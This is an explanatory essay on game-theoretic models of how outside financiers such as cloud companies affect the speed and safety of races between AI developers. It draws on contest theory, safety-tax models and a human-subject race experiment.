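# Technology races in which outside financiers can back either side

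## The runners, the prize and the financier

A technology race is a competition between developers who want to reach the same technical goal and gain far more from reaching it first than second. Such races often cost more than the developers can pay. Suppose two companies are building the same powerful machine. Each has a workable design and a team of engineers, but neither has the cash to finish. The first to finish will take most of the market. Careless work by either company could cause an accident that ruins both and injures bystanders. A fund has enough money to finance one company to completion or both part of the way.

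The companies are the runners and the fund is the financier. The financier builds nothing itself, but its money may affect how fast the runners go, how dangerous the race is, and who sets the terms. Speed and danger tend to rise together, but a runner can be careful or careless at any speed. The financier may be able to get a runner to accept terms it dislikes, or the runner may set the terms because somebody else will pay if this financier won't. A fund could easily speed up a race without gaining any say over it.

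AI development has financiers of this sort. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by US Federal Trade Commission staff, put Microsoft's publicly reported investment in the developer OpenAI at $13.75 billion. For OpenAI's rival Anthropic, it gave $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. All three financiers also develop their own AI models, so treating runners and financiers as separate is a simplification.

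### Why both runners can end up worse off

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs, which measure how good each player finds each outcome. A player's best response is the strategy that serves that player best, given what the others are doing. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The players are then in equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash), though the outcome may still be bad for them.

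The Prisoners' Dilemma is the standard example of a game with an unpleasant outcome, and the payoffs that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives for it fit a race well. If both runners hold back, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both rush, each gets 1. Rushing is the best response whether the rival holds back (3 beats 2) or rushes (1 beats 0). So both rush and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had held back.

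Lowering the 3 to a 1 turns the game into a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a deer only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Sharing the deer is worth 2 to each, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter whose partner leaves to chase a hare gets nothing. The game now has two equilibria, one where both stay and one where both leave, because each hunter does best by doing what he expects the other to do. Neither hunter can gain by leaving a partner who stays, so the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of assurance that the other will stay.

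*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each push a technology forward until they decide to stop for good. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from pushing on, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does, as in a Prisoners' Dilemma. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too, as in a stag hunt. The paper begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was open to advocating a pause if every competitor would pause as well, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their statements fit both a stag hunt and a Prisoners' Dilemma, because players in either game prefer joint restraint to a joint rush. The games differ in whether a firm would keep to the pause once its rival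 had stopped.

In a Prisoners' Dilemma, a financier who wants both runners to hold back has to change what they stand to gain, whereas in a stag hunt it may be enough to convince each runner that the other will hold back.

Repeated play can also sustain restraint. If two players keep meeting with no known last meeting, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then never trust it again, and the fear of losing later cooperation may outweigh one quick gain. This deterrent is weaker in a race for a single prize, since a runner that breaks its word in the final stretch may never need its rival's trust again. But a long race gives each side many chances to observe the other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down and resume at will while safety research advances at a steady rate. Of their two main patterns of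 play, racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is moderate, and only restraint is when it is high. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

### The prize, the disaster and the temptation to cut corners

The prize is whatever the winner gets and the loser doesn't, such as a market or a patent. The leader is the runner that is ahead, through more progress or lower costs, and the laggard is the one behind. A shared disaster is harm that falls on both runners, and on others, whichever runner causes it.

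A runner can often move faster by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model of this tradeoff. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its standing in the race is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest standing wins. The winner's precautions then determine the chance that its machine works safely instead of causing a disaster. One team cuts its precautions slightly to get ahead, the other responds by cutting its own, and this continues until neither gains from cutting further. By then the danger may be very high.

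How much risk each team takes depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins and has no reason to take risks, while a team with full enmity considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader can take full precautions without losing the race only if it is far ahead. Outside money can lengthen or shorten a lead, so its effect depends on which team receives it as well as on the amount.

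The trade is harsher in some races than in others. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) call the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one the "safety tax". They say the tax may be small or nonexistent when customers refuse to buy anything unsafe, and give self-driving cars as an example. A race to build such a product would need much less outside correction.

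Where the tax is heavy, a runner has two reasons to go faster than would suit both runners together. It wants to win the prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two reasons for AI developers. Gan's worked example has three developers moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research effort, chosen to serve the developers jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the figures are not forecasts. The more useful finding for a financier is that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule for all of them,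 because the others slow only part of the way. A financier with influence over only one developer can therefore limit only part of the danger.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent do the same. Their choices varied with the opponent's previous behaviour and their own place in the race, and those who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option. An idealised game differs greatly from a company with a board and a legal department, but the result suggests that the runner who is behind is the most tempted to develop unsafely. That runner may also be the one most in need of money.

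The models differ on whose carelessness can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's can. Jensen and colleagues analyse that case and one in which every runner carries its own risk. In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger comes from whichever firm is furthest ahead. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, funding a laggard adds no direct danger until that firm catches up, though it may frighten the leader into hurrying.

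### Ways of backing a runner

The simplest form of backing is a gift. The giver gets nothing back and, unless it pays in instalments, has little influence over the runner after paying. A lender is repaid a fixed sum with interest if the runner stays solvent and gets nothing extra from a big win, so it has more reason than a shareholder to dislike a gamble. A shareholder owns part of the runner and therefore part of the prize. It may have votes or a board seat to press for caution, but it also wants its runner to win.

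Under a purchase contract, the buyer promises to pay for the machine once it is finished and can write its requirements into the order. The runner must raise the money to build the machine, perhaps by borrowing against the contract. An outsider can also supply something scarce that the runners need, such as engines or computing power, and can favour one runner by charging it less or supplying it sooner.

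None of these forms of help guarantees that the runner will use it as the financier would like. Jensen and colleagues study an outsider who can set the price of computing power for rival developers and wants them to be safer. But the same chips can be used to make a system safer or more capable, and the developer decides the split. The developer can divide cash between the two in the same way. This problem motivates the safety condition, a requirement on how carefully the runner works that the financier attaches to its money.

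Actual deals mix these forms. The FTC staff found that the three AI partnerships gave the cloud companies equity and certain rights to revenue, and gave the developers discounted computing power. The developers also committed to spend a large part of the investment on their backer's cloud services, so much of the apparent cash was really a supply of a scarce input. The backers also gained rights of consultation and control, to varying degrees.

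Whatever the form, the financier can back one runner, both, or neither. If it backs one, it can also promise not to fund the other. This exclusivity protects the runner, since the financier could otherwise back its rival later. In the FTC's study, the cloud companies held the exclusivity rights, which protected them as financiers by limiting the developers' freedom to deal elsewhere.

### Two kinds of financier

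Some financiers want a return, and others want the technology to be safe. A financier who wants a return may still care about a disaster, because it would wipe out the investment, but has no reason to count the harm to everyone else.

A financier can care about safety in two ways. *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) compares two rules for a fund that cares about the harm firms do. Under the narrow rule, the fund counts only the harm done by firms in which it has invested. It buys into firms that would have been clean anyway, and dirty firms get their money from somebody else, so a safety-minded financier that follows this rule has no effect on the race. Under the broader rule, the fund compares the harm done if it invests with the harm done if it stays away. Only a fund that follows the broader rule can change what a firm does, and it must accept a financial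 loss to do so.

A financier might threaten to fund a runner's rival unless the runner accepts its terms. Game theorists call a threat credible if the party making it would want to carry it out when the time came, and empty otherwise. To test the threat, one therefore assumes that the runner has already refused and asks what the financier would do next.

A return-seeking financier loses almost nothing by switching to a rival whose prospects are about as good, so the runner should believe its threat to do so. If the rival is just as careless, however, a safety-minded financier that switched would be funding the danger it wants to reduce, and a runner that understands this can refuse its safety condition without much fear. The threat becomes credible again if the rival would accept the condition, because the financier would then be glad to switch.

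The financiers' positions can reverse with the opposite threat, to walk away and fund nobody. A financier that wants a return will not easily leave a profitable deal over safety, and the runner knows it. One that thinks its money would do harm in careless hands has a reason to leave that does not depend on profit. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates the general point with nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits that plaintiffs file in the hope of a settlement. Going to trial would normally lose the plaintiff money, so the threat of a trial is empty, but sunk costs or a non-monetary payoff can make it credible. A financier's concern for safety is a non-monetary payoff, and it can make the threat to walk away more credible while making the opposite threat less credible.

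### When outside money matters

All of this presupposes that the runners need the financier. A runner that can fund itself, or get equally good terms elsewhere, loses nothing when a particular financier refuses, so the refusal gives it no reason to speed up, slow down or give way. Oehmke and Opp build their model around this case. In it, profit-seeking investors will fund any firm, clean or dirty, that offers a normal return, and the firm can always fall back on them.

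The condition fails for some runners. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of $13 billion for the second quarter of 2024 alone, and an outside fund would have had little to offer it. Independent developers were in a different position. The FTC staff cite Amodei's estimate, from April 2024, that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the figure would reach $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The scarce resource may be specialised chips rather than money. Some developers reportedly waited months for servers with these chips, and a developer in that queue depends on its supplier no matter how much cash it has.

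The terms of the money matter as much as whether the runner can get it elsewhere. A financier that takes a loss to offer better terms than the market gives the runner something it can't replace, even when ordinary capital is plentiful. The broader kind of fund in Oehmke and Opp's model influences a firm this way, for instance by buying its bond at a premium on the condition that it uses the cleaner method. If the firm is also short of capital, the fund does best to finance a larger clean project than profit-seeking investors would support. However, the firms in the model are not racing for a prize. A runner that agrees to work more slowly and safely may lose the race, so a financier would have to compensate it for the lost chance of winning as well as the cost of the precautions.

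## How outside money changes the speed of a race

Economists usually study the pace of a race as a contest, a game in which each side can raise its chance of winning a prize by putting in more effort. Effort is anything that produces progress, such as engineers' hours or computing time. Outside money can make each unit of effort cheaper, as when a supplier sells a developer chips at a discount, or it can come as a lump sum that a side keeps however hard it works. These two forms have quite different effects, and cheaper effort is easier to analyze.

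### When effort buys a chance of winning

The most common model is the lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each runner's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the first runner puts in effort x and the second puts in y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y).

Suppose the winner gets a prize worth V, and the two runners put in efforts x and y, which cost them a and b per unit. The first runner's expected profit is Vx/(x + y) − ax. It adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by what the unit costs, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = a. Likewise, Vx/(x + y)² = b for the second runner. Adding the two equations gives V/(x + y) = a + b, so total effort is V/(a + b). Substituting this into the equations gives x = Vb/(a + b)² and y = Va/(a + b)².

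If the prize is 100 and both runners pay 1 per unit of effort, each puts in 25 units. If a financier halves both runners' costs, each puts in 50, so total effort doubles from 50 to 100. Each runner still wins half the time and spends 25 of its own money, so its expected profit stays at 25. If the financier halves only the first runner's cost, the first puts in 44.4 units and the second 22.2, for a total of 66.7.

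Total effort is a good measure of speed when the timing of success depends on luck. If each runner commits its effort at the start, and that effort determines its chance of a breakthrough in any given month, then doubling the total halves the expected wait for the first breakthrough.

Competitors are seldom equal, so suppose each unit of effort costs the leader 0.5 and the laggard 1.5. The financier can reduce either competitor's unit cost by 0.25.

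| | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning | Financier's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 75% | 0 |
| Leader backed | 49.0 | 8.2 | 57.1 | 86% | 12.2 |
| Laggard backed | 40.8 | 16.3 | 57.1 | 71% | 4.1 |

A given per-unit subsidy speeds up the race by the same amount whichever side receives it, because speed depends only on the sum of the two sides' costs. But the financier pays three times as much if it subsidises the leader, which uses three times as many subsidised units as the laggard would. A financier that cared only about speed would therefore back the laggard.

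The runners also react differently when the financier backs their rival. When it backs the leader, the laggard cuts its effort from 12.5 to 8.2 because each unit of effort now improves its odds by less, which economists call the discouragement effect. When it backs the laggard, the leader raises its effort from 37.5 to 40.8 to defend its lead. The reactions differ because the first runner's best response to the second runner's effort, y, is √(Vy/a) − y, which rises with y only while the first runner is putting in more effort than the second. The runner putting in more effort therefore responds to extra effort from its rival by working harder, while the other runner responds by cutting back.

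Some of the literature seems to contradict these totals. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) describes the "common wisdom" that both contestants reduce their effort as the ability gap between them grows. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2020), in *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests*, likewise list low effort among the results of unequal ability. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as effort. When two runners are equal and the financier halves the costs of one, each runner's own spending falls from 25 to 22.2, as the common wisdom predicts. But the favoured runner now gets two units of progress for each unit of money, so total progress, which is the relevant quantity for the speed of a race, rises.

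Real contestants may also react differently from the model's equilibrium players. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, which uses darts as its test case, considers players who reason only a limited number of steps ahead. Under one version of this assumption, the weaker player tries harder when the gap is modest and reduces effort only when the gap is large. A small subsidy to the leader might then make the laggard try harder.

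### When the greater effort always wins

In a lottery contest, a runner that works twice as hard as its rival loses a third of the time. In many races, the same lead in effort makes winning more likely. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. A simple way to vary it is to raise both efforts to a power r before comparing them. The runner that works twice as hard wins four times in five with r = 2, and about 97 percent of the time with r = 5.

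The all-pay auction is at the far end of this scale. The runner that makes the greater effort always wins, and the loser gets nothing back. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, work out its equilibria and note that economists use it to model research races. They also show that lowering a runner's cost of effort is equivalent to raising the value of its prize. A runner that pays 2 per unit of effort for a chance at 100 behaves like one that pays 1 per unit for a chance at 50. A financier that halves a runner's cost therefore in effect doubles that runner's prize.

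Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the leader and 50 to the laggard, and both pay 1 per unit of effort. No pair of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium. If the leader always chose 30, the laggard would either choose 31 or give up, and if it gave up, the leader would be wasting nearly all of its 30. Both must therefore randomize. The laggard never goes above 50, so the leader can secure a profit of about 50 by going just past that. In equilibrium, the leader picks its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 50, averaging 25, and the laggard's expected profit is zero at any effort up to 50. The laggard stays out half the time and otherwise picks uniformly from the same range, averaging 12.5 overall. Total expected effort is 37.5.

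If a financier doubles the leader's value to 200, the leader's average effort stays at 25, because it still only has to beat a rival that will never exceed 50. The laggard now stays out three quarters of the time and averages 6.25. Total effort falls to 31.25, so the financier's money slows the race. If the financier doubles the laggard's value instead, both runners have a value of 100, each averages 50, and total effort rises to 100.

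The lottery contest gives different totals for the same prize of 100 and the same costs.

| | Total effort, lottery contest | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| No backing (costs of 1 and 2) | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Leader's cost halved | 40 | 31.25 |
| Laggard's cost halved | 50 | 100 |
| Both costs halved | 66.7 | 75 |

The winner's expected effort may be a better measure of speed in an all-pay auction than total effort, since only the winner's effort produces the machine. Both measures move in the same direction. The winner's expected effort is 29.2 with no backing, 27.1 when the financier backs the leader and 66.7 when it backs the laggard.

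Backing the laggard speeds up the race in both models, and in the all-pay auction it speeds up the race more than backing both sides does. Backing the leader speeds up the race in the lottery contest but slows it down in the all-pay auction. So whether outside money speeds up a race depends on who receives it and how decisive a small lead is.

The slowdown can appear even when a race isn't perfectly decisive. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) reports a result by other economists that whenever r is 2 or more, the contest has an equilibrium with the same expected spending as the all-pay auction. Results differ when r is below 2.

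The slowdown is more sensitive to what the runners know. The all-pay calculation assumes that each runner knows exactly what the prize is worth to the other. Kirkegaard instead assumes that each runner knows its own value but only the range of its rival's possible values and how likely each one is. If the runners start out equal, making one slightly stronger then leads both to spend more, however small the uncertainty is, provided every value in the range remains possible. Total spending rises by half as much as it would if both runners became stronger by the same amount. If each runner knew the other's value, the same slight advantage would lower total spending.

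This is a serious objection to any plan to slow a race by favouring one of two close rivals, since rivals rarely know each other's costs precisely. The objection is weaker when the gap is already wide, because in Kirkegaard's model too, a laggard facing an overwhelmingly strong rival spends almost nothing.

Both contests also assume that the leader's progress doesn't help the laggard. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, show that the formula for every Tullock contest builds in discouragement, because more effort by the leader always makes the laggard's next unit of effort less effective. The all-pay auction is the extreme case. They call this effect suppression and build a contest that also allows the reverse, which they call empowerment. Strong patents favour suppression, because a leader's research gives it exclusive control of the best line of work.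 Where rivals can copy, license or hire away what the leader has learned, the leader's research makes the laggard's next unit of effort more productive. A financier that backs the leader in such a field could make both runners work harder. However, the model is static, so it compares environments and doesn't follow a single race over time.

### Lump sums and runners short of cash

A runner chooses its effort by comparing what the next unit costs with how much it adds to the chance of winning. A lump sum changes neither, so if two runners in a lottery contest each want to put in 25 units and can pay for them, giving one of them 1,000 doesn't change the race. That runner saves the money or pays it to its shareholders.

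A gift works differently on a runner that can't afford its preferred effort. If the second runner in the contest with a prize of 100 and costs of 1 has only 10 in cash and can't borrow, it spends all 10. The first runner's best response is 21.6, for a total of 31.6. A gift of 15 lets the second runner reach 25, and the first runner also rises to 25 despite receiving none of the money, which brings the total to 50. Any money beyond the first 15 has no effect.

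Runners can usually borrow or sell shares, so few face a hard limit like this one. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) models the more realistic case in which a firm can raise outside money. Each firm must pay a fixed cost to enter a patent race and then chooses how intensely to do research. A firm without enough cash raises the difference from an investor, who can't check how hard the firm works and takes a share of the profits from winning to break even. The firm then does all the work for only part of the reward, so it works less. The more cash a firm has of its own, the smaller the investor's share and the stronger the firm's reason to work.

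With two firms in the race, extra cash has no effect on a firm that could already finance its best level of effort. For a firm that couldn't, extra cash raises its effort and its chance of winning. It also raises the rival's effort, by a smaller amount, because research in this model continues until one firm succeeds, and a faster competitor makes waiting less valuable. In a lottery contest, a firm that was behind would reduce its effort instead. Past a certain point, though, the added competition can make the race unprofitable for a weak rival, which then drops out.

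Schroth and Szalay also assume that rivals can't see how a firm has financed itself. That seems right for one drug project inside a large company, but it leaves out firms that announce enormous funding rounds partly to scare off competitors.

They tested the theory on US drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999, matched to the accounts of publicly traded firms. The records list the winner of each patent but not the losers, so they estimated which firms had been racing. For each race they took the four firms with the most heavily cited earlier patents in the same line of research and the ten other firms most likely to win. Success may itself increase a firm's cash, so they also used earlier accounts and the characteristics of rivals to isolate the part of a firm's cash that its current success couldn't explain.

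For the most heavily cited patents of 1995 to 1999, a firm's average chance of winning a race was 0.08. A one-standard-deviation increase in its cash raised that chance by 0.047, or almost 60 percent. A similar increase in its total assets, which it could pledge to lenders, would have doubled its chance. Before 1985, the effect of cash was clear only for the most heavily cited quarter of patents.

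These figures show who wins but not whether the winner finishes sooner, because the chances of winning each race add up to one whatever its pace. Research spending is closer to a measure of speed. Schroth and Szalay found that a doubling of a firm's cash was associated with an increase in research spending of at most 43 percent in 1990 to 1994 and of 100 percent in 1995 to 1999. Rivals' spending also tended to move together, which fits the prediction that they respond to each other, although they may have seen the same scientific opportunities. The spending figures cover each firm's whole research budget, not just the one race. The sample also leaves out private firms and start-ups, where Schroth and Szalay expect shortages of money to matter more.

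### Races in stages

A runner in a lottery contest or an all-pay auction chooses its effort once. In a longer race, the runners pass milestones, see who is ahead and adjust their effort. A small model of this adjustment has two equal runners play up to three lottery contests in a row. Each unit of effort costs a runner 1, and the first to win two contests takes a prize of 100.

The solution starts from the last stage. If each runner has won one stage, the last stage is an ordinary lottery contest for 100, in which each puts in 25 and expects a profit of 25. If only the first stage has been run, the leader gets 100 if it wins again and faces a level final stage worth 25 to it if it loses, so it is playing for the difference of 75. The laggard gets a level final stage worth 25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it is playing for only 25. The leader puts in 14.1 and the laggard 4.7. In the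 opening stage, each puts in 16.4.

Total effort therefore starts at 32.8, drops to 18.8 once somebody is ahead, and jumps to 50 if the laggard catches up. A financier that pays for the laggard to catch up after the first stage starts the most intense part of the race. One that pays for the leader to complete its second stage ends the race at once and reduces total effort, so less effort doesn't always mean a later finish in a staged race.

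Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in a fuller model in which progress depends partly on luck. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap shrinks.

A lead can even drive rivals out of the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start is enough. If the leader can see the follower coming and always stay a step ahead, the follower would pay for the whole race and still lose, so it does better to quit at the start. The leader then has no rival to hurry it. But if the follower can leapfrog, meaning jump into the lead before the leader can react, it has a reason to stay and the competition continues.

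In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* by Harris and Vickers (1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only runner. If the rival does affect the winner's behaviour, it does so only in the first stage. Who wins depends on factors including how much each runner values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. A financier could change a runner's efficiency by making its inputs cheaper. But in a race like this, money that still leaves the laggard bound to lose will often not change the pace, while a much smaller sum given to a runner that is almost level may decide the outcome.

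Adding more stages doesn't restore the lost effort. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies what happens as a contest grows from a best-of-three to a best-of-five and beyond, without limit. As long as the rules let a front-runner accumulate an advantage, the runners' total expected effort stays below the value of the prize, however long the contest becomes. In an all-pay auction between two equal runners, by contrast, total expected effort equals the value of the prize. A financier therefore probably can't rely on a long race to keep both sides working at full effort.

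Evidence is mixed on whether leaders in real industries try harder. Schroth and Szalay cite one study of British drug companies in which leading firms innovated more often, and another of the disk drive industry from 1971 to 1988 in which leaders were less likely than laggards to improve their product. They point out that the disk drive market rewarded every firm that innovated, while a drug patent rewards only the first. Laggards should be less discouraged when the second firm to innovate still profits, so a subsidy to the leader is less likely to make them drop out.

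### What falling behind does to a runner

A discouraged laggard in these models can go faster only by paying for more effort. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) also let participants gain speed by giving up safety.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2. Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units, and the opponent earned 0.6. Two Unsafe players earned 2 units each, and two Safe players earned 1 each.

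Playing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out the player's earnings from the race. A player who chose Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half of that. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and about 56 percent of the time in the 60 and 90 percent groups. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent, but they weren't. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

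The finding about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis, and it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead went with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers on average, as expected when Unsafe is the faster choice.

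The rules of the game may be enough to explain the pattern, even if players don't fear falling behind. Only the winner can suffer the setback, so a player with no hope of catching up earns more in every round by choosing Unsafe. A player with a safe lead has good reason to slow down to protect the prize. A company whose carelessness would hurt it even if it lost the race would have more reason for caution than the laggards in this experiment.

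Even so, the experiment shows that the contest models leave out easy but dangerous ways to catch up. A financier that backs the leader and opens a gap may expect the laggard to ease off. If the laggard has such an option, it may take that instead, and the race will then slow less than the all-pay auction predicts. Backing the laggard gives it less reason for a desperate move, but also brings the competitors level, which is when the staged models predict the greatest effort.

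The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor in the experiment. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe and the two were an average distance apart. This association doesn't prove that one choice caused the next. If it reflects imitation or self-defence, a laggard may respond more to how the leader uses a financier's money than to the size of the lead it buys.

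## How funding one runner or both changes the risk of disaster

In the contest models, runners choose only how hard to work, so money can change who wins and how fast, but not the danger. Models of dangerous races also let runners choose how much safety to give up for speed. Jensen and colleagues include an outsider who can make development cheaper, so their results apply directly to financiers. The other main models have no financier, so the effects of money have to be inferred from how each model works.

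Much of this work starts from the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and some maximum. Its precautions are a number between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its machine works safely. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team wins, and its precautions equal its lead divided by its enmity, up to the maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk of competing. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.4 ahead takes precautions of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

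If skill ranges from 0 to 2, their formulas give an average risk of 42 percent for two teams with full enmity. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 23 percent, while having five teams with full enmity raises it to 67 percent. The race is safer when teams know less, with the risk for two teams falling to 33 percent if each knows only its own skill. The risk is zero if neither knows even that, because a small cut in precautions is then unlikely to change the winner.

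Suppose a financier's money raises a team's skill by 0.3. If the leader in the first example gets it, the lead grows from 0.4 to 0.7 and the risk falls from 60 to 30 percent. If the laggard gets it, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. Funding both equally leaves the lead and the risk unchanged. This reasoning favours backing the leader, but it assumes that money only raises skill, and a real team can also spend money on safety.

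### A discount for both runners

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each runner buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in a lottery contest. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which cancels the prize and costs every runner a further amount. Two equations describe what the computing power buys:

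performance: p = B·x^β

safety: s = A·z^α / p^θ

The runner uses x computing power for performance and z for safety. A and B measure how productive the runner is at each, and α and β measure how quickly the benefits of adding more computing power shrink. Safety is the odds that the runner does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of not causing one. The safety tax is θ. When θ is large, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

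Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a runner doubles its spending on both safety and performance. Its performance rises by 41 percent. With a θ of 0.5, its safety odds rise by 19 percent, so a runner that was 90 percent safe becomes 91.5 percent safe. With a θ of 2, its safety odds fall by 29 percent, and the same runner becomes 86 percent safe.

This explains Jensen and colleagues' first result. When the runners are identical, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. A financier that offers both runners a discount therefore increases the danger when the safety tax is heavy and reduces it when the tax is light. The equations are too complicated to solve in general, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium for many parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in every test. They call the results robust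 observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results.

Nobody knows which side of the cutoff AI development falls on. Jensen and colleagues offer thin evidence, citing one study in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. That suggests there is a trade-off but doesn't show how large it is.

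Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the effect of extra resources on risk depends instead on the number of firms. They model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety.

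Above the critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation in a two-player race and calls it the "Suicide Region". Because the disaster harms the winner and the loser equally, it doesn't affect the decision whether to move first.

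A financier in that position can't rely on the runners' fear of disaster to keep its money safe. Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of runners and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. A private financier usually couldn't limit the number of runners.

### A discount for one runner

An outsider who can charge the runners different prices has more power to reduce the risk. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one runner can make disaster as unlikely as the outsider wants. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured runner doesn't have to put everything into performance and can use its cheap computing power to make its system very safe. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely. As one runner's price falls below its rival's, safety at first gets worse unless the safety tax is low, and improves only once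 the price advantage is large. A cautious financier who starts with a small discount, planning to increase it if things go well, might therefore see bad early results and give up before the subsidy begins to help.

The result holds only if the prize is fixed. A runner that profits from better performance even without a serious rival will keep spending on performance after its rival has fallen behind. Many developers can charge more for a more capable product, so in their case even a very large subsidy may not remove all of the danger.

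With subsidies of ordinary size, the risk of disaster depends on which runner receives them. Jensen and colleagues compare two runners, one twice as productive as the other at turning computing power into performance, and halve the price of computing power for one or both. They first assume that either runner can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If the safety tax is light, it is safer to subsidise the less productive runner, because a wider gap would push that runner to cut corners. If the tax is moderately heavy, the best policy is to subsidise only the more productive runner, which can then compete less hard, and if it is very heavy, the best policy is to subsidise neither.

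When only the winner can cause a disaster, the laggard's carelessness matters much less. The more productive runner is then the better one to fund, unless safety becomes much easier as performance rises (θ below −1). A financier therefore needs to know whether a laggard in its industry can also cause a disaster. A laboratory that is behind can still release a dangerous organism during an early experiment, while a developer whose machine is harmless until it's finished can cause a disaster only by winning.

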